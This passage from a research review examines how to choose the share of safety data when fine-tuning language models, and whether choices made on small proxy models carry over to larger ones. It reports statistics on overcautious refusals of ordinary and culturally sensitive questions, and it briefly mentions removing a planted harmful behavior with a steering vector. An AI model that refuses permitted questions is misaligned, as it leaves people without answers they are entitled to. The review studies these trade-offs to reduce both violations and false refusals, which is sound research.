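Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion using survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared how often models refused sensitive questions, such as those about gender equality or religious tolerance, with how often they refused ordinary ones, such as how important family is. On average, the instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of ordinary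 ones. Among 17 models of known size, the rank correlation between size and this increase in refusals was weak and not statistically significant (0.169, p = 0.517).

With only 17 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation is roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The training method made a clearer difference. OLMo 3 32B refused 9 percent of the sensitive questions after SFT, 19 percent after preference tuning and 36 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that these refusals depend on the training method rather than the number of parameters.

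Even if they are right about finished models, models of different sizes may still need different safety shares. Developers can adjust the training data to the size of the model, as Meta did. If a developer tunes each mixture until the refusal rates are similar, the finished models will show no relationship between size and refusals, however much their safety shares differ. A team has to control the training data to find out what safety share a larger model needs.

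Earlier safety training can also hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. In *Safety Mid-Training*, the 1.7B model that had been through mid-training had a violation rate of 11.2 percent with no safety data in SFT. The 8B model without mid-training had a rate of 12.6 percent after SFT on its own reasoning, in which half the examples were safety data. Someone who saw only the final models might conclude that small models need less safety data than large ones.

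Models sold under one name can differ in more than size. The developer may have filtered their pretraining data differently or released them months apart. A small model may also have been trained to imitate a larger one (distillation), and it could have picked up some of the larger model's refusals before anyone added safety data to its mixture. Scoring can add another difference. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their two safety scores agreed less at 1B.

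The same safety data can improve one model's safety far more than another's. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned two reasoning models on STAR-1, a safety dataset generated with the model DeepSeek-R1. On a safety benchmark scored from 0 to 1, the average rose by 0.39 for a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview. Granite scored higher than the Qwen model before fine-tuning but lower afterward.

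Jia and colleagues think the Qwen model gained more because STAR-1 resembles the text it had learned from during distillation. Qwen also predicted the hardest tokens in STAR-1 better than Granite did, which supports their explanation. The comparison covers only two models, which also differ in architecture. Still, the gap in gains is large enough to be a problem for anyone who chooses a proxy from another family. If the team had used Granite to search over shares of STAR-1, it might have seen almost no change in safety and concluded that the data was useless. The same could happen within one family if the 70B model learned by imitating the model that wrote the safety data and the 1B model did not.

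## Tests that carried a choice made on a small model to a larger one

The comparisons in the previous section used models of several sizes trained on the same data. A more direct test is to choose a data mixture with a small model, train a larger model on it, and measure how often the larger model refuses. ProxyMix, a 2026 method, comes closest to this. Its developers used a 410M model to learn how to replay safety data and applied the result to an 8B model, which kept most of its refusals. However, they transferred a rule for adjusting the mixture during training, not a fixed share of safety data.

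### How ProxyMix works

*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on one task after another. Training on each new task can make a model forget what it learned earlier, including when to refuse. Replay, which mixes data from earlier tasks into the new training, reduces this forgetting, but developers have to decide how much of each earlier dataset to include. In ProxyMix, a small neural network called a controller sets these amounts as training goes on.

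The experiments use five sequences of three to five tasks. One of them starts with safety data and continues with code, writing and mathematics. The method has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a 410M model from Pythia, a family of open models, on the tasks in order.
2. Every 50 training steps, measure its loss on held-out examples of the current task and each earlier one.
3. Normalize each loss by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Give the controller these values, their recent changes, the current task and the progress through it.
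4. Let the controller set the shares of the current and earlier tasks for the next 50 steps. It gets no information about later tasks.
5. Reward the controller for good results and adjust it by reinforcement learning, over 200 complete runs of the small model.
6. Freeze the controller and use it to set the mixture while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B.

The reward at each decision is

−Δz − λR + βS.

Here Δz is the change in normalized loss on the current task, and R is the average rise in normalized loss on earlier tasks, counting any fall as zero. S is a safety score, equal to the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus a penalty for false refusals. The constants λ and β set the weights on forgetting and safety.

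Normalizing the losses lets the same controller work at both sizes. Suppose the loss on safety data is usually 2.0 on the small model, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 1.2 on the large one, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A rise to 2.10 on the small model and to 1.25 on the large one both normalize to +1, so the controller responds to both in the same way.

The controller also responds to the 8B model's own losses. If that model forgets its safety training sooner than the 410M model did, its loss on safety data rises sooner, and the controller can add more replay. This feedback can correct for some differences between the models, unlike a fixed replay share copied from the small model.

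Training the controller on the 410M model and then using it once takes as much computation as 2.4 ordinary 8B runs, compared with the equivalent of 121 runs for training it on the 8B model.

### Which tasks the models forget

The method depends on small and large models forgetting the same tasks, which Shihab and colleagues call forgetting mirroring. To test for it, they trained models of different sizes on each sequence with the same simple replay rule. They then measured what fraction of its score on each task a model lost after training on later tasks. For example, a drop in code score from 60 to 45 is a loss of 0.25. The table gives the rank correlation between the small and large models' losses, averaged over the sequences.

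| Small model | Large model | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 410M | 6.9B | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 1.4B | 8B | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

Shihab and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere with each other in similar ways in models of different sizes. The pattern of similarities between the tasks' gradients closely matched in the 410M and 6.9B models (0.88, where 1 is identical), which supports this.

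The correlations are high, but each sequence has few values to rank, from three for a sequence of three tasks to ten for a sequence of five. The paper also reports no correlation for the 410M and 8B models used in the main experiment, only a plot in which their rankings look similar.

More importantly, the correlations measure which tasks a model forgets most, not what share of safety data gives the best refusals. Two models could both forget safety most and still need very different amounts of replayed safety data to prevent it.

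### Refusals on the 8B model

The sequence that starts with safety data is the best test, because the 8B model has to keep refusing correctly through three later tasks. Shihab and colleagues compared ProxyMix with several other ways of choosing the replay data. These included a fixed mixture from DoReMi, which raises the shares of sources with high excess loss on a small model, and InsCL, which replays earlier data according to how similar its instructions are to the current task's. The last column below is the percentage of harmful prompts not refused plus the percentage of harmless prompts not answered.

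| Replay method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% replay | 58.7 | 89.1 | 52.2 |
| Random, 30% replay | 67.3 | 86.4 | 46.3 |
| DoReMi, fixed mixture | 69.4 | 87.6 | 43.0 |
| InsCL | 74.8 | 87.2 | 38.0 |
| ProxyMix, controller from the 410M model | 81.2 | 88.3 | 30.5 |
| Controller trained on the 8B model | 82.5 | 88.1 | 29.4 |

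Raising random replay from 10 to 30 percent led to the usual trade-off: the model refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. With ProxyMix, the model refused 11.8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than with DoReMi and answered slightly more of the harmless ones, so the safety gain did not come from refusing prompts indiscriminately.

The controller trained on the 410M model also did almost as well as the one trained on the 8B model. Their total error differed by only 1.1 points, which could be noise because the paper gives no margins of error for these rates. This is good evidence that training on a small model can produce a useful replay rule.

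Unlike a fixed mixture, the controller varied the share of safety data widely during the run. It replayed the most safety data just after the safety stage, then less while the model learned code. It raised the share again during the writing stage, when the change in style began to weaken refusals but before the loss on safety data peaked.

### The missing fixed mixture

A team that wants a single safety share needs to know how much it loses by choosing that share on a small model. ProxyMix's results do not show this, because Shihab and colleagues did not tune a fixed mixture on the 8B model. The table arranges their overall safety scores, averaged over all five sequences, to show which result is missing.

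| | Learned on a small model | Learned on the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture changes during training | 85.8 (ProxyMix) | 87.0 |
| Mixture stays fixed | 79.2 (DoReMi); 79.0 (average of ProxyMix's mixtures) | Not tested |

When the mixture can change during training, learning the rule on a small model lowers the score by 1.2 points. Replacing ProxyMix's changing mixtures with their average lowers it by 6.8 points. How well a small model guides the choice of a fixed mixture depends on what the best fixed mixture would score on the 8B model. If it would score 80, the small model is nearly as good a guide as the large one. If it would score 86, most of DoReMi's shortfall comes either from choosing the mixture on a small model or from DoReMi's objective, which does not reward refusals.

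Other experiments also suggest that fixing a mixture can lower scores, by amounts that vary. When Corrado and colleagues trained a 7B model for helpfulness and coding, sampling equally from both tasks gave an average score 4.7 to 6.3 points below the two versions of AutoMixAlign, which change each task's weight during training. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the gap was less than one point. A better fixed mixture might have narrowed the larger gap.

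In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea without safety data. Their controller gives more training data to whichever skill is furthest below its target, and training stops once every skill reaches its target. They recorded the controller's choices on one model and repeated them in the same order on a larger one. Across six pairs of model sizes, this used an average of 51.0 percent less training data than giving every skill an equal share. Combining the same choices into a fixed mixture used 42.3 percent less.

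For one of those pairs, a 70M and a 12B model, repeating the 70M model's choices saved 39.4 percent of the 12B model's training data over eight runs, as much as running the controller on the 12B model itself. The researchers first trained the 12B model on equal shares for three rounds to find the point in the small model's sequence that best matched the 12B model's progress. They also used those three rounds to set a fixed mixture for the 12B model, but one of the eight runs with that mixture failed to reach all the targets.

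Choi and colleagues also gave RegMix, which chooses a fixed mixture, a larger search budget. The mixtures it found did better on the 70M model, but the results at 12B rose and fell. A more thorough search on a small model may therefore find a mixture that suits only that model.

### What the safety reward contributed

When Shihab and colleagues removed the safety reward, ProxyMix's overall safety score fell from 85.8 to 78.4, slightly below DoReMi's 79.2. Average accuracy fell much less, from 66.9 to 65.7 percent. With low loss as its only goal, the controller was therefore no better for safety than DoReMi's fixed mixture. The reward came from a 410M model's responses, so even a model that small seems to have provided useful information about refusals.

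The safety score is hard to interpret. It is defined as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus a penalty, so it cannot be higher than that rate. Yet the paper reports a score of 85.3 and a refusal rate of 81.2 percent for ProxyMix on the sequence that starts with safety data. The separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts are better evidence.

Only one of the five sequences includes a safety task, so in the other four the controller had no safety data to replay. If removing the reward had affected only that sequence, its score would have had to fall by 37 points to lower the average by 7.4. Removing the reward probably also changed which other tasks the controller replayed, but the paper does not break this result down by sequence. The drop shows that the reward mattered, but not how much of the effect came from choosing a better share of safety data.

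### Where ProxyMix can fail

Shihab and colleagues found that the small model was a poorer guide for medical and legal tasks. It had learned too little about these subjects for its losses to show which data needed replay. Some tasks, such as mathematical reasoning and code, can also conflict in larger models but not in small ones. Both problems could arise with detailed safety policies. The small model might be unable to learn the policies' distinctions, and a later task might interfere with them only in the larger model.

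The controller also needs reliable measurements. When the researchers added noise to the validation losses, average accuracy fell from 66.9 to 64.4 percent. They warn that the controller cannot keep a model from forgetting how to respond to a type of attack that the safety validation prompts leave out. They recommend rechecking forgetting mirroring for each new set of tasks and models, and suggest using a larger proxy or adjusting the controller on the target when agreement is weak.

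A new dataset may need the same check even if the task label hasn't changed. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on the general collection Tulu 3 and found that neither consistently caused less forgetting. It attributes this to forgetting being dependent on more detailed properties of the data than its subject. A controller that learned how one writing dataset affects refusals might therefore incorrectly predict the effect of another.

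### Ranking ordinary data by its effect on safety

Another experiment carried a ranking to larger models and measured violations directly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that are harmless in themselves but weaken a model's safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on safety data to find the direction in which each kind of training moves the parameters. They then computed how a single training step on each ordinary example would move the parameters. They gave an example a high risk score if that step went more in the unsafe direction than in the safe one.

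The researchers scored the examples on Qwen3 8B, sorted them by risk, and formed five groups of 1,000. They fine-tuned larger Qwen3 models on each group and measured the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Risk according to the 8B model | Unsafe answers, 14B (%) | Unsafe answers, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 55.1 | 28.9 |
| High | 22.2 | 9.8 |
| Middle | 9.8 | 8.0 |
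| Low | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Lowest | 7.1 | 2.0 |

The order was the same at both sizes, apart from one tie at 14B. But the rates differed, with the riskiest group causing almost twice as many unsafe answers at 14B as at 32B. As with proxy P in the opening example, a team with a limit on violations would still have to test the target model.

The result could help a team choose the general data in its mixture. It is less useful for choosing the safety share, because all the groups consisted of ordinary examples and the experiment did not count false refusals. The groups also differed greatly in risk, which makes them easier to rank than safety shares that are close together. An 8B model is also a much larger proxy than most teams would want to use.

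### Dividing an annotation budget

A good choice can transfer to a larger model even when the exact best one does not. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, where the choice was how to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and the reinforcement learning or preference tuning that follows. They gave SFT 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the examples, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples.

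The main experiments covered Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 7B. Some tasks also used a 14B Qwen2.5 model and the newer Qwen3 family. The four tasks were mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. None measured harmlessness, and the helpfulness score does not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

For each model, they found the near-optimal region, meaning the splits that scored within a set tolerance of the best score. At the largest tolerance, 10 percent, this region covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range of splits in most tasks. They then checked what fraction of a small model's near-optimal splits were also near-optimal for a larger model. These regions generally transferred more reliably than the single best split, which often changed with model size, especially in the Qwen2.5 family.

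They turned this into a procedure. A team tests the five splits on the smallest model in the target's family, using the target's full budget, and picks the middle of the near-optimal region. In tests on models up to 8B, the chosen split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3 percent of cases with a 5 percent tolerance and 97.1 percent with a 10 percent tolerance.

A split can easily fall within a wide near-optimal region, so the researchers also compared the smallest models' splits with an even split of the budget, which requires no search. They did this for three combinations of task and model family. With a 5 percent tolerance, the small models' splits were near-optimal for the target 90 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 60 percent for the even split. With a 10 percent tolerance, the figures were 95 to 100 percent and 70 to 100 percent. The small models therefore helped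 identify good splits, especially under the tighter tolerance.

Larger models generally had wider regions, which also makes transfer easier. This is partly because the tolerance is a percentage of the best score, so when the best score is higher, a split can fall more points below it and still qualify. When the researchers allowed the same loss in points at every size, the regions still transferred better than the single best split in three of four settings. The exception was mathematics with Llama, where the 8B model had only one near-optimal split. That split was also the best one on smaller models, so the single best split transferred unusually well.

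Some other post-training choices transfer less well. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods for Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics. Of the five methods tested at both sizes, SFT was best at 1.5B and SimPO, a variant of DPO, was worst, but at 7B their positions were reversed. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.9. A team that chose SFT on the small model would have lost 9.4 points on the large one, more than even a 10 percent tolerance allows, though part of the gap came from SFT answers in the wrong format. Safety shares may transfer better than training methods because neighboring shares, like neighboring budget splits, use nearly the same data and should usually give similar results.

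The budget procedure has a clear advantage for a safety search because the small model trains on as many examples as the target, so the team does not have to decide whether to carry over the share of safety data or the number of safety examples.

However, its grid and tolerance would need to change. Steps of 25 points would miss most of the useful differences between safety shares, since several of the best shares in earlier experiments were 10 percent or less. A 5 percent tolerance is also too loose for refusals. If a model trained on the best mixture refuses 98 percent of harmful prompts, the tolerance would allow a mixture whose model refuses 93.1 percent, and violations would rise from 2 to 6.9 percent. A team should set the tolerance in percentage points, separately for violations and false refusals.

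Choosing the middle of the region could also be a mistake if larger models consistently need less safety data, as the Llama Team found. In the toy model from the previous section, shares of 30 and 40 percent are within two points of the small model's best result. The procedure would choose 35 percent, which gives the large model a regret of about 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for the small model's best share, 30 percent.

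## Making the search account for model size, and checking its answer

The best share of safety data may change with model size, and a team can account for this in three ways. It can include model size in the formula that predicts the results. It can search at or near the target model's size by averaging trained models instead of training new ones. Or it can use small models only to draw up a shortlist, then test a few mixtures on the target. Researchers have tried the first two on pretraining data with good results, but the studies below did not measure refusals.

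### Mixture laws that include model size

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size N and the number of training tokens D. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, add the mixture to the formula in two ways. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where hᵢ is the share of source i and the other letters are constants fitted to small runs. Model size has a term of its own, so a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the mixture. The best mixture is therefore the same at every size, which is rank invariance written into the formula.

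Their joint law replaces the constants A and B with quantities that depend on the mixture:

A(h) = (a₁h₁ + … + aₖhₖ)^p and B(h) = (b₁h₁ + … + bₖhₖ)^q.

One mixture can now gain more than another from a larger model, so the best mixture can change with scale. This requires fitting more constants, 5 + 4k for k sources instead of 5 + 2k.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412M to 1.4B parameters, then predicted the losses of 3B models on seven sources. The average error was 1.39 percent for the additive law and 1.30 percent for the joint one. The joint law was much better on Wikipedia, but the additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources. For models trained on text and images, they fitted the laws below 1B parameters and tested them at 8B, where the additive and joint laws had average errors of 0.77 and 0.65 percent, respectively. Under the joint law,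 larger models should get more text, yet mixtures chosen with the two laws performed about equally well. The largest language models, at 7B parameters, were used only to compare the chosen mixtures with two standard ones, not to test the predicted losses.

An error of 1.3 percent can be larger than the difference between competing mixtures. In the *Olmix* experiments, for example, the two ways of fitting regressions led to 1B models whose scores were only 1.2 percent apart. An error that is the same for every mixture does not change the ranking, but an average error does not show how much of the error is shared across mixtures.

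Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, start from the knapsack argument about model capacity described earlier. Their law, called CAMEL, is

L = C + Σ Kᵢ / (wᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ),

where M is the model's size and wᵢ is how much of component i the mixture contains. The components are hidden ingredients of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning, and the fit estimates how much of each a dataset contains. If every β is the same, M factors out of the sum and the best mixture never changes. If they differ, the components with a small β make up more of the remaining loss as models grow, and the best mixture shifts toward them.

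CAMEL was also tested at a larger scale. Li and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. They fitted the law on models of up to 7B parameters (150M active) and used it to choose a mixture for a 55B model (1.2B active). The model averaged 53.2 percent on seven benchmarks with that mixture, compared with 52.6 percent with a mixture from Shukor and colleagues' approach and 51.4 percent with one optimized on small models and used unchanged. The 0.6-point lead over Shukor and colleagues' approach could be noise. In a separate test on a larger model left out of the fit, CAMEL predicted the loss more accurately than their approach did. It also predicted that the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with model size while the best shares of mathematics and code fall.

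A third law helps explain why the best mixture changes. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) show that if sources only competed for capacity, the best training mixture would match the importance the team gives each source, at any model size. They add a noise term, Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ), which is large when the model has seen few examples from source i. This term shifts the best mixture toward sources that are hard to learn. Their law averaged 1.53 percent error on RegMix's 1B models, versus 2.21 percent for the additive law. That test used new mixtures at a single size, and their tests at larger sizes stopped at 1B. If the noise term applies to fine-tuning, borderline prompts should need an especially large share in short runs, because they are scarce and hard to learn.

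### What a size-aware law would need for refusals

A law for safety data would have to predict the violation rate and the false refusal rate, each as a function of the mixture and the model's size. CAMEL has a second step that could serve as a template. It converts losses into benchmark accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k · L + B)),

where L is now a list of losses on many validation sets and k holds a weight for each. Li and colleagues fitted the curve on 80 checkpoints (saved copies of models) and tested it on 20 others, with low errors on 14 benchmarks. Checkpoints from different points in the same run all count, so this step adds little cost. For refusals, better inputs than loss would be the log-odds scores discussed earlier.

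The range of shares that the laws cover is a harder problem. Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws on mixtures in which every source had a share of at least about 10 percent. CAMEL's derivation assumes that the mixtures differ only mildly, and its runs raised or lowered each share by a fifth, for example from 10 percent to 12 or 8. A search over safety shares might run from 1 to 20 percent, so a team would have to fit new constants over that range and might need a different formula. Smooth laws also cannot predict a threshold that lies above the largest model size used to fit them.

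The toy model from the section on model size, with V = e^(−as) and F = bs, shows what such a law could offer. Suppose that the small model has 1B parameters and the large one 70B, and that a and b change as powers of model size:

| Model size | a | b | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8.0 | 0.60 | 32% |
| 3B | 10.1 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 8B | 12.5 | 0.43 | 27% |
| 70B | 20.0 | 0.30 | 21% |

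If a team copied the 1B model's share to the 70B model, its regret would be about 2.1 percentage points. Copying the 8B model's share would reduce the regret to 0.7 points, and fitting the trend in a and b over the three smaller models would give the right share. Even if the team overestimated a at 8B by a tenth and extrapolated from the 1B and 8B results alone, it would choose about 18 percent and have a regret of only 0.3 points. All this depends on the trend continuing from 8B to 70B, which the team cannot confirm from the small models.

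### Searching at the target's size by merging models

Merging gives a way to try many mixtures at full size without training on each. The team trains one copy of a base model on each source, then averages the copies' parameters:

merged model = base + Σ αₖ (copyₖ − base).

The weights αₖ stand for the shares of a mixture. Trying a new mixture only requires taking a new average, which needs almost no computation, and testing the merged model.

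Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version DeMix in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They trained seven copies of a 1.7B model on 30B tokens each, and half of each copy's data was general text. To check the merged models, they trained 96 models of the same size on real mixtures for 50B tokens each. The table compares DeMix with ordinary proxies, which were the same size but trained for less time. The rank correlations are averages over general, code and mathematics benchmarks.

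| Proxies | Tokens used to train them | Rank correlation, all 96 mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 short runs | 224B | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 longer runs | 1,344B | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| DeMix, 112 merged models | 211B | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Merging ranked the mixtures about as well as ordinary proxies that used six times as many tokens. It was less reliable among the best mixtures, which are the ones a team has to choose between, and on general benchmarks the correlation among these was zero. The mixtures that DeMix chose at 1.7B did better than RegMix's when Li and colleagues used them to train an 8B model.

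*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses carefully selected data. The sources were mathematics, code, SFT data and a group of web and other text. Each copy of the 8B-parameter model trained on only 5B tokens, compared with 200B for a full run. Over 12 full runs, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92 for the overall score, with values from 0.72 for language to 0.98 for knowledge. The chosen mixture also beat a hand-tuned one on a 16B model, but the jump in size is smaller than it seems because both models activate 1.4B parameters per token.

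Neither DeMix nor MergeMix tested refusals, and there is reason to doubt that their results would carry over to them. Merging works if each data source moves the parameters in its own direction and the movements add up. Wang and colleagues show that this holds to a first approximation in short runs. But merging leaves out how each source's effect changes as the other sources move the model.

For refusals, those interactions may matter a great deal. What follows is inference, with invented numbers. Suppose a copy trained only on safety data has log-odds of +6 for refusing a certain harmful request, a copy trained only on general data has −4, and merging averages the two. With a weight of α on the safety copy, the merged model's log-odds are

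−4 + 10α,

so it starts to refuse when α reaches 40 percent. At 10 percent the log-odds are −3, and it complies. But several of the experiments described earlier found that a real safety share of 10 percent or less prevents most violations. In mixed training, refusals keep moving the parameters for as long as the model gets them wrong, so even a small share can have its full effect. Averaging just scales that effect down to a tenth. A team that searched with merged models might therefore conclude that it needs several times too much safety data.

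Merged models also predict absolute scores poorly. Wang and colleagues found a consistent gap between merged and trained models, and DeMix's merged models scored only 68 percent as high as the trained models in mathematics. A constant gap doesn't change how mixtures rank by accuracy, but it could put them all on the same side of the refusal threshold, where they would look alike.

A team could reduce the problem by merging copies that are closer together. It might train one copy with a 2 percent safety share and another with 20 percent, both with borderline prompts and general data. An equal average of the two would approximate a model trained with an 11 percent share, and the team could measure the error by training one model on a real 11 percent mixture. DeMix's results offer some support, since its rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when the copies trained on no general data. On a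 70B model, though, training two copies for the full length would use both large runs in the opening example, so the team would have to rely on shorter runs.

### Testing a shortlist on the target

The third remedy needs no new theory. The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. An SFT run of 50M tokens then takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations at 1B and 2.1 × 10¹⁹ at 70B, so three runs at 70B take about as much computation as 210 runs at 1B.

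A middle size can make the shortlist better without adding much to the bill. Here is one possible plan, with costs counted in 1B runs:

| Step | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mixtures at 1B, with two learning rates and three seeds | 72 | 72 |
| Best 4 mixtures at 8B, with three seeds | 12 | 96 |
| Best 2 mixtures at 70B | 2 | 140 |
| Total | 86 | 308 |

Testing all twelve mixtures once at 70B would take 840 units. The plan adds fewer than 308 to the team's total, because the team would have had to train one 70B model anyway and can release the better of the two.

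The two large runs should not always be used on the small model's top two mixtures, which in the toy model do not include the large model's best one. A team can instead do the runs one after the other and use the first result to choose the second mixture. In the toy model, the small model's best share is 30 percent. At that share, almost all of the large model's errors are false refusals, so the team would try a lower share next, and 20 percent is the best on the list for the large model. If the first run had shown many violations and few false refusals, the team would have tried a higher share.

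Small models are good enough for choosing the shortlist if it includes mixtures that are near-optimal for the target model. The annotation-budget experiments showed that this is easier than finding the target's single best mixture. The team still needs enough test prompts at 70B to tell the shortlisted mixtures apart.

### The dispute over evidence from small models

How much a team should spend on large runs depends partly on how far it trusts small ones. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) claim that safety methods developed on small "analog" versions of a large model, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, reliably transfer to the full-size model. They therefore want regulators to make frontier labs release analogs of their largest models so that outside researchers can use them to develop safety methods.

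Most of Upadhyay and colleagues' direct evidence concerns steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. In one experiment they cite, a vector found in a 0.5B model almost removed a planted harmful behavior. When researchers translated the vector for a 1.5B and a 3B model, the rate of that behavior in those models fell from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. The researchers also tested other behaviors, including refusal. Upadhyay and colleagues give two reasons to expect such transfer between model sizes: models of different sizes come to represent concepts in similar ways, and their capabilities change smoothly with size.

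In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical. They treat a small-scale experiment as an estimate of what the same change would do to a large model. They argue that good experiments on small models can establish the effect at that size, but only experiments at the larger scale can show whether the effect is the same there. They add that researchers cannot study a behavior in models smaller than the size at which it emerges.

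The skeptics have the better argument about safety shares. A steering vector shows where a model represents a behavior, but it gives little information about how many examples it takes to train that behavior. Also, the largest model in the steering experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues describe in detail had only 8B parameters. The ranking of mixtures can change even when behavior changes smoothly with model size. In the toy model, both error rates change smoothly with size, but the best share still falls from 32 to 21 percent. Under the proposal, labs would distill an analog model from the large model, so it could inherit refusals, which would make it a worse proxy for choosing safety shares.

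Smooth change does help if a team measures several sizes and extrapolates, as a size-aware law does. König and colleagues also accept that a field can learn over time which small-scale results to trust. They give the example of pretraining loss, where researchers have checked small-scale predictions against large models many times. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that behaviors unique to the largest models might limit transfer, and they call for continued testing. Both positions leave room for someone to train small and large models on the same safety mixtures and publish the comparison. Once such comparisons exist for a few model families, a team with two large runs could rely on them instead of repeating them.

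### A direct test

*Safety Mid-Training* comes close to this experiment, but with too few safety shares and too little data on false refusals. A fuller test could work as follows:

1. Take pretrained models of at least four sizes from one family, such as 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. They should have had similar pretraining data and no safety tuning, and the small ones should not be distilled from the large ones.
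2. Fine-tune every model on the same grid of safety shares, for example 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, with the same number of examples in total. Use the same safety text at every size, and keep the ratio of borderline to harmful prompts fixed.
3. Try three ordinary learning rates for each share and size, not the very small ones that suit rankings by loss, and choose among them on prompts kept apart from the final test.
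4. Repeat each run at the chosen rate with two more random seeds.
5. Measure violations and false refusals on the same prompts with the same judge, and count unusable answers separately.

That makes five runs for each of seven shares at each size, or 140 in total. With runs of 50M tokens, the training would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, as much as 41 runs at 70B. This is far more compute than the team in the opening example has, but a small amount for a large developer. By the same 6ND estimate, pretraining the largest Llama 3 model, with 405B parameters, took more than 40,000 times as many operations.

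The researchers would then compare each smaller model with the 70B model on three measures: the rank correlation between the two models' orderings of the shares, the regret from using the smaller model's best share in the 70B model, and whether the 70B model's best share was among the smaller model's top two. They should repeat these calculations for several weightings of the two errors.

These numbers need baselines. A random pair from seven shares includes the best one 29 percent of the time, so a proxy should do clearly better than that. For regret, the baseline can be a fixed share, such as 10 percent, chosen without any search. If two sets of 70B runs that differ only in their seeds rank the shares differently, no proxy can be expected to match either ranking perfectly. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers could identify the 70B model's best share with some of the seeds and compute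 regret with the others.

The researchers could also use the same data to test the first remedy. They would fit a size-aware law to the 1B, 3B and 8B models, use it to predict both error rates at 70B, and check whether the share of safety data chosen from those predictions has a lower regret than the share copied from the 8B model. Repeating the smaller models' runs with twice as many examples would show whether to carry over the share of safety data or the number of safety examples. These repeats would add relatively little compute, because the 70B runs use most of it. A full set at the three smaller sizes would take about as much compute as twelve of the original 70B runs.
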